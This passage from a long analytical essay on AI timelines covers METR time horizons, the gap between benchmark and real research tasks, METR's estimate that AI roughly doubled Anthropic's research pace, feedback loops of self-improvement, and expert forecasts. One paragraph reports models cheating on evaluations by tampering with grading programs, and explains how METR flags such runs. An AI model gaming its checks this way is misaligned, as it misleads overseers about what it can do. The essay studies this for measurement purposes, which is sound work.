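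The law predicts loss, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses OpenAI's published data on this first phase of training. The results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although METR's horizon rose about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and from the shift to models that reason before answering. Results from the first phase have improved again since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph of these results is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the comparison.

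Part of the recent growth could be a one-off gain. Companies have moved more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the total. If the share rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing power without any new chips, but a company can make that shift only once.

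Electricity sets a limit too. Suppose that computing power for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, reaching 625 times today's level in four years. If chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, the run would still need about 163 times as much power. A run that uses 300 megawatts today would then need 49 gigawatts in 2030, roughly a tenth of average US electricity use. If computing per dollar improved at the same rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $163 billion. Chip factories couldn't easily keep up either, because the number of machines that print chips would only double in four years at the 20% annual growth that Wiblin gives.

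Fivefold growth is therefore very unlikely to last until 2030, but slower growth would only delay the trend. If computing power just doubled each year while better algorithms continued to make the same hardware three times as effective, effective computing power would grow 6-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If doubling the horizon still required the same increase in effective computing power, each doubling would take six months instead of four, and the wait for a horizon of one working year would grow from 28 months to 42. The shortage would add a decade only if it were much more severe or also slowed algorithmic progress.

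### What agents do inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence against taking benchmark trends at face value comes from the AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the first detailed figures in September, and its November update extended them to October. From March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

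Naam uses data of this kind to estimate real horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague or impossible instructions and faults in the agents' tools. He finds that benchmark scores would imply horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

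OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives the following horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows support very different forecasts. At 50% success, the length of real tasks that agents can complete is growing almost as fast as it is on METR's tasks, and agents would be able to complete tasks a working year long in late 2030. At 80% success, reaching that length would take about another 20 years. Agents became much better at hard tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The 80% row matters more for powerful AI, since a system that works alone for weeks won't have someone to catch its mistakes. A 50% success rate may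 still be enough to speed up research if people can quickly see which attempts failed.

But the 19-month doubling time is sensitive to small changes in the data, because the 80% horizon is far shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate it. If agents had completed 14% of the longest tasks in March instead of 13%, the doubling time at 80% would be about 8 months, while the doubling time at 50% would fall only from 5.0 months to 4.3. Naam has a longer series, but even that covers less than a year.

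The mix of tasks may also have changed. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. An agent with these success rates whose tasks are half monitoring and half serving code would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers came to trust it and serving code rose to three-quarters of its tasks, its success rate would fall to about 39%, although the agent is no worse. Its success rate could also rise without any improvement in the agent if staff learned which tasks to avoid giving it.

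### Why agents do better on tests

Part of the gap comes from how METR and the companies count human time. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so they take about as long as a new hire would. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. He also gets his figure of 33 by comparing OpenAI's 16 minutes with a horizon of almost nine hours, which he derived from index scores. The gap is only about 12- to 15-fold if the comparison uses Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 to 4 hours at 80%, although OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October. The contractors' lack of context could explain most of a gap that size.

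Test tasks also have complete instructions and a definite right result, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try next and whether an answer is any good. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. An agent's code may pass every check and still need hours of repair before anyone can use it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions the same problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

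*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing evaluations is part of AI research, so failing at it bears directly on whether AI can take over the field.

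Cheating can also distort test results. A model may pass an automatic check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Their decisions can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model passes 60% of 16-hour tasks but cheats in one pass out of six. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is 16 hours. If METR counts it as success, the horizon is 26 hours, assuming the model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as Mythos Preview's. With a 75% pass rate and cheating in one pass out of three, the horizon would be either 16 or 59 hours, a difference equal to more than seven months of progress if horizons double every four months. But counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model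 that could have done the task honestly.

### How forecasters answer

In April, before OpenAI published its data, the AI Futures Project explained why it relied on METR's trend. It accepted that the trend has flaws but called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months, and Lifland put it at 4.5. They also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. That revenue would be hard to explain if agents were useful only on benchmarks.

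A constant gap between tests and real work would delay their forecasts but not overturn them. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam agrees that exponential growth quickly makes up such differences, and credits the group with having expected a large gap. Kokotajlo's threshold already allows for such a gap. If real tasks are ten times harder than METR's, a horizon of one working year on the test corresponds to five weeks of real work.

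Cautious forecasts have also done poorly recently. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member says that software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 felt much too conservative by February. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how AI progress then sped up in a way that Kokotajlo had considered only about 4% likely. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

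These are strong replies to Naam's point about the size of the gap, but they don't address his claim that the gap is growing. If reliability on real tasks doubles every 19 months while test horizons double every four months, the gap doubles about every five months, and no fixed allowance can correct for it. The forecasters could still be right about AI research, but that would take a different argument from extrapolating METR's curve. If unreliable agents are enough to speed up AI research, the faster research might then solve the reliability problem.

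### A test on the same real tasks every few months

To find out whether test scores are a good guide to real work, researchers could draw a few hundred tasks at random from what AI companies' staff did in a given month, including tasks that nobody would have given to an agent. The set should include some tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing the next experiment, and the companies would have to keep all of them out of training. Before any agent tried the tasks, specialists who know the projects would time themselves on some and estimate how long the rest would take. Each new model would then attempt the same set, and METR would run its own test on the same models for comparison. Independent reviewers who didn't know who or what had produced each result would judge whether it was usable, and would count cheating separately.

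Keeping the tasks fixed removes the problem of a changing mix, and the test would probably need only a year. In that time, the real horizon would grow 8-fold with a four-month doubling time but only 1.5-fold with a 19-month one. On tasks where agents now succeed half the time, success would rise to about 80% in the first case and 57% in the second, assuming a curve like the one from OpenAI's October data. A few hundred tasks could easily distinguish these results. If success reached 80%, forecasters could keep METR's trend and add a fixed delay for real work. They would need some other reason to expect powerful AI by 2030 if it reached only 57%.

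## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anyone who extends a past trend assumes that research will continue at roughly the same pace. If AI takes over more of the research, the pace rises and powerful AI arrives sooner than the trend implies. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away at the old pace. If research now runs twice as fast and stays at that speed, the wait is five years. If it starts at twice the old pace and then keeps doubling every year, the wait is about two years and two months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

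In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Several forecasters then changed their predictions to an earlier date, 2027. Whether they were right depends on how accurate the estimate is and whether the speed-up will keep growing.

### When a speed-up sustains itself

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a new paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models how AI may speed up AI research and whether that feedback could sustain itself. Better algorithms speed up research by letting a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

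Suppose doubling the efficiency of a company's algorithms makes its research *s* times as fast, and the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. The next doubling takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. If *s* is greater than *d*, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company never buys another chip. If *s* is smaller than *d*, progress slows down, even if AI does all the research.

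For example, let *s* be 1.5 and let the first doubling take a year. If *d* is 1.3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the fifth takes less than seven months. If *d* is 1.8, each takes 20% longer, and the fifth takes just over two years. The true value of *s* is probably below 2, even though algorithms that are twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, because those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments and might pursue the same ideas.

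Companies also keep buying chips, which adds to progress whatever *s* and *d* are. AI could therefore double the pace of research once without accelerating it further, so a speed-up is not yet evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The team saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

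METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project came to share this view, though some disagreement remained. They had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

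The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it previously made in 18 to 34 months.

The result relies heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could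 argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

The result also depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's earlier pace was a quarter higher than the scores suggest, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

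The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has at times understated how much more useful models were becoming. But the index mainly covers tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. This is probably the most important limitation, given the gap between tests and everyday research at OpenAI.

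### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but there are other possible causes other than AI. Anthropic could have found better methods, hired better researchers or improved its data. METR thinks that such factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster growth began, and that AI's share grew afterwards.

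Interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

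METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its early 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, but the developers believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a lot since then, but repeating the trial has been difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the experiment would understate its benefit. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

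The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can produce. In one standard economic model, if coding used to be a share *a* of the work, eight times as much code multiplies total output by 8^*a*. Output therefore doubles if coding was a third of the work, which was Narayanan's estimate for software engineers, and rises 2.8-fold if it was half.

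Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the useful amount would have grown only fourfold, and with coding making up a third of the work, output would rise by about 60%. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if each researcher's output did double, the pace of progress would not, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

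### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld data from METR because it considered the data too sensitive.

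METR concedes that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. Publishing everything would therefore not have ended the argument, but it would have let outside researchers judge whether 80% was a sensible guess.

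ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a government agency could still examine it in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

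In the public, redacted version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

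The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

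This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic over such a report in 2026. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the February risk report and found that its conclusion lacked adequate support. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself. By November, METR believed something like this had happened.

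### How much research AI does on its own

METR's interviewees said that even at Anthropic, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish highlighted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

However, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part. Both findings can be true if Claude mostly leads the easier work, which may contribute less to improving the next model.

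Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which often describes how a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 90% in early 2027. Both curves would be misleading if the last 10% of the work proved much harder than the rest, as Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars suggests.

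OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In OpenAI's October figures, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own, which suggests that the intern still needs close supervision. OpenAI has found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, which fits METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers better than the 1.9 for Anthropic.

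The clearest failures are still the two research projects by agents whose results the original authors rejected. Two cases are a small sample, and outsiders may not see agents at their best. The forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A company can have an agent try a thousand ideas and keep the one that works, if it can tell which one that is.

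### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. METR's numbers give about the same result. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range.

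A 1.7-fold speed-up puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of all progress comes from adding chips at a steady rate and half from better algorithms, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If experiments limit algorithmic progress so much that it grows only with the square root of researchers' output, that output has to rise almost sixfold. On the same assumptions, the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make total progress about 2.2 times as fast, so their answers are closer to METR's estimate than they look.

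The group's AI Futures Model simulates this process. It starts from assumptions about how many chips and staff a company will have, then estimates how much of the coding AI can take over. It also estimates how good AI becomes at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Coding labour and the chips set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them. The improved algorithms that result, together with the chips available for training, produce better models, which then take over more of the work.

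Before METR's report, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. In March, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029. In November, the authors gave it between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving by January 2028.

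They used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
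| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The date in the last row moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. This is because AI's contribution grows less steeply in the runs that meet this extra condition than in most of the runs that reach 1.7 by November.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most rely on Anthropic data from roughly the same months, so an error in those data would make several of the dates too early. The straight-line method, however, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without further acceleration from automation. Its 2027 date therefore depends on the recent pace being real and on research taste continuing to improve along with it, but not on a self-sustaining loop.

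Keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as correct. Suppose the model was right to give a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. METR's report should then raise the chance that the speed-up is real to 25%. That figure is too low if the model was wrong, which the authors consider likely, and other evidence from Anthropic points in the same direction as METR's. But forecasters with good reasons for their earlier views should not abandon them because of one measurement, particularly when they can't see most of the evidence.

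Some people had expected an acceleration of this size. Mowshowitz says he made only minor changes to his views, and points out that Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up for 2026, between 1.15x and 1.3x.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam's September estimate, which predates METR's report, implies that each improvement in AI leads AI to produce a further improvement 0.1 to 0.2 times as large. The loop would sustain itself if this ratio, *r*, reached 1. METR's figures convert to *r* in the same way, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration in every case.

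| Total acceleration | Speed-up due to AI | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.6 | 0.62 |

METR's main estimate implies feedback two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but its lowest figure is consistent with his. All the figures are below 1. The conversion is crude because it assumes that each improvement has already had its full effect, but a model that finished training in October has barely begun to contribute to its successor. *r* is also not fixed. If AI's contribution grew from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November, *r* rose from about 0.17 to 0.41 in six months. At that rate, it would reach 1 about 15 months later, in early 2028, unless a bottleneck slowed the increase.

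Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck, since AIs doing research need chips for their experiments just as people do. Wiblin thought that progress might only double even if AIs replaced all of Anthropic's staff. If METR is right, the company has already come close to doubling its pace with people still in charge, so a shortage of chips may matter less than he feared. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A 12-month assessment also can't show that AI could keep speeding up its own development for years.

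AI's poor judgement could be a more lasting obstacle, since a computer can't easily check whether a research direction is good. But even if people still had to make some decisions, and these took a tenth of the time the research takes now, research could become up to ten times as fast, which would shorten a decade to a year. Most of the decade would remain only if decisions that people alone can make took up most of researchers' time, which seems unlikely at a company whose staff already report large gains from AI.

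### Evidence that could settle the question

Outsiders will soon be able to check part of METR's finding. The best public models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If the whole industry is now moving at twice its old pace, they should gain about 28 points in the year to November 2027, or about 20 if the correct multiple is 1.4. Companies may hold back their best models for longer, so Epoch would need to know when each model finished training. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them. Repeating that work would help show whether faster gains on benchmarks lead to faster progress elsewhere.

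Companies would have to run an experiment to find out how much of the acceleration AI causes. Anthropic could randomly assign similar research projects to teams, with some using its newest model and others a year-old model, and give every team the same number of chips. Few people would refuse to take part, because everyone would still have AI to work with. Reviewers would then compare how much each project improved the company's models, since hours worked and lines of code are poor measures of research. If the teams with the newest model made twice as much progress, METR's 80% would look about right or even too low.

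To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, researchers need a record of how much work and computing power each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took. The loop is self-sustaining if each doubling speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next doubling grows. Anthropic has shown METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency and on its spending on AI agents, and could share the data in confidence with a government agency. An easier test is to repeat METR's assessment in mid-2027. If AI's contribution is still close to 1.7-fold, the loop is not compounding in the way the AI Futures Model predicts, and the recent pace would be the only remaining basis for the group's 2027 dates.

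## How much weight do surveys and past forecasts deserve?

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates come from six authors, who in August all expected a longer wait. Surveys and forecasting websites draw on hundreds or thousands of people, and their dates are mostly later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest answers from superforecasters and from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys academics who have published at leading AI conferences. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can post a prediction and revise it later.

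| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | TED-AI, able to automate all white-collar work | Not given; 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 | None |
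| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | Only if this happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | Only if this happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
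| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

### Why the dates range from 2027 to 2050

Much of the range in forecasts comes from differences in how they define the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It also can't cost more than five times as much as the human labour, so a system that did a $50-an-hour job for $300 an hour would fail. This definition requires less skill than Amodei's Nobel Prize standard but more breadth, and a single occupation that was hard to automate could delay the date. Because the system must be on sale, a company could also have powerful AI in its own data centre for years before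 anything qualified.

Metaculus defines general AI by fixed tests, which include holding a two-hour conversation that convinces judges the system is human and assembling a model car. A system could do both without being able to run a research programme, while a system that was brilliant at research but had no robotic skill would fail. The site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Its median wait from weakly general AI to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added like this, and fewer people answered the superintelligence question, but treating these dates as a single coherent forecast would still be unwise.

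The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without this condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Panelists were also predicting one another's future opinions, which may lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, needed a correction because critics found that it had misreported the answers to another question of this kind.

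Some of the answers are old. When AI Impacts ran its survey, the best model from that period that METR has measured was GPT-4, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, still lists the survey's date of 2047 among the main expert estimates. That date was already 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. Even the institute's panel answered six months before METR reported on Anthropic.

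People also choose whether to take part, and according to the review, surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about their field. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but among people with the same job, response rates may still have varied with opinion. The selection effect is stronger at the AI Futures Project, whose authors work there because they take short timelines seriously.

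Members of a panel can also disagree widely, which the panel's median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave at most a 30% chance.

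### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The two AI Impacts dates show how much wording matters. The survey asked some participants about tasks and the rest about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Yet even the date by which respondents saw a 10% chance was a decade later for occupations, 2037 rather than 2027.

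Respondents may have pictured a clever program when they read "task" and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". Whatever explains the difference between their answers, they can't have had a firm date in mind. Neither answer deserves to be quoted alone, and a ten-year change in the forecast between two surveys means little unless both used the same wording. AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some people for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability and others for its probability by a given year.

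### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario made unusually specific predictions, which its authors later graded. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

The misses went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an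 error.

The scenario places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the transition to take longer because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The measure closest to the scenario's central claim is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors' own estimate of that was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue, which depends on what customers find useful, had since overtaken the prediction. The objection was sound at the time. But if METR's November estimate is right, research acceleration has gone from the scenario's worst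 miss to five months ahead of it within a year, so the grade for 2025 was a poor guide to 2026.

The group did not predict this either. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. By mid-November, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and thought some people were overreacting.

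### Experts who expected too little

Panels have often underestimated near-term AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (summarized by Rose Hadshar with the institute). Superforecasters gave AGI about a 1% chance by 2030. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

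The same thing happened with METR's benchmark in 2026. When the panel's spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. They forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. Either the experts foresaw a sharp slowdown soon after 2026 or, more likely, many of them didn't check their two answers against each other.

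Some forecasts overestimated progress. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the best model got 81%, though they also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author, a specialist, reports that he underestimated progress. He had expected time horizons on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

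### Amodei's 90% of code

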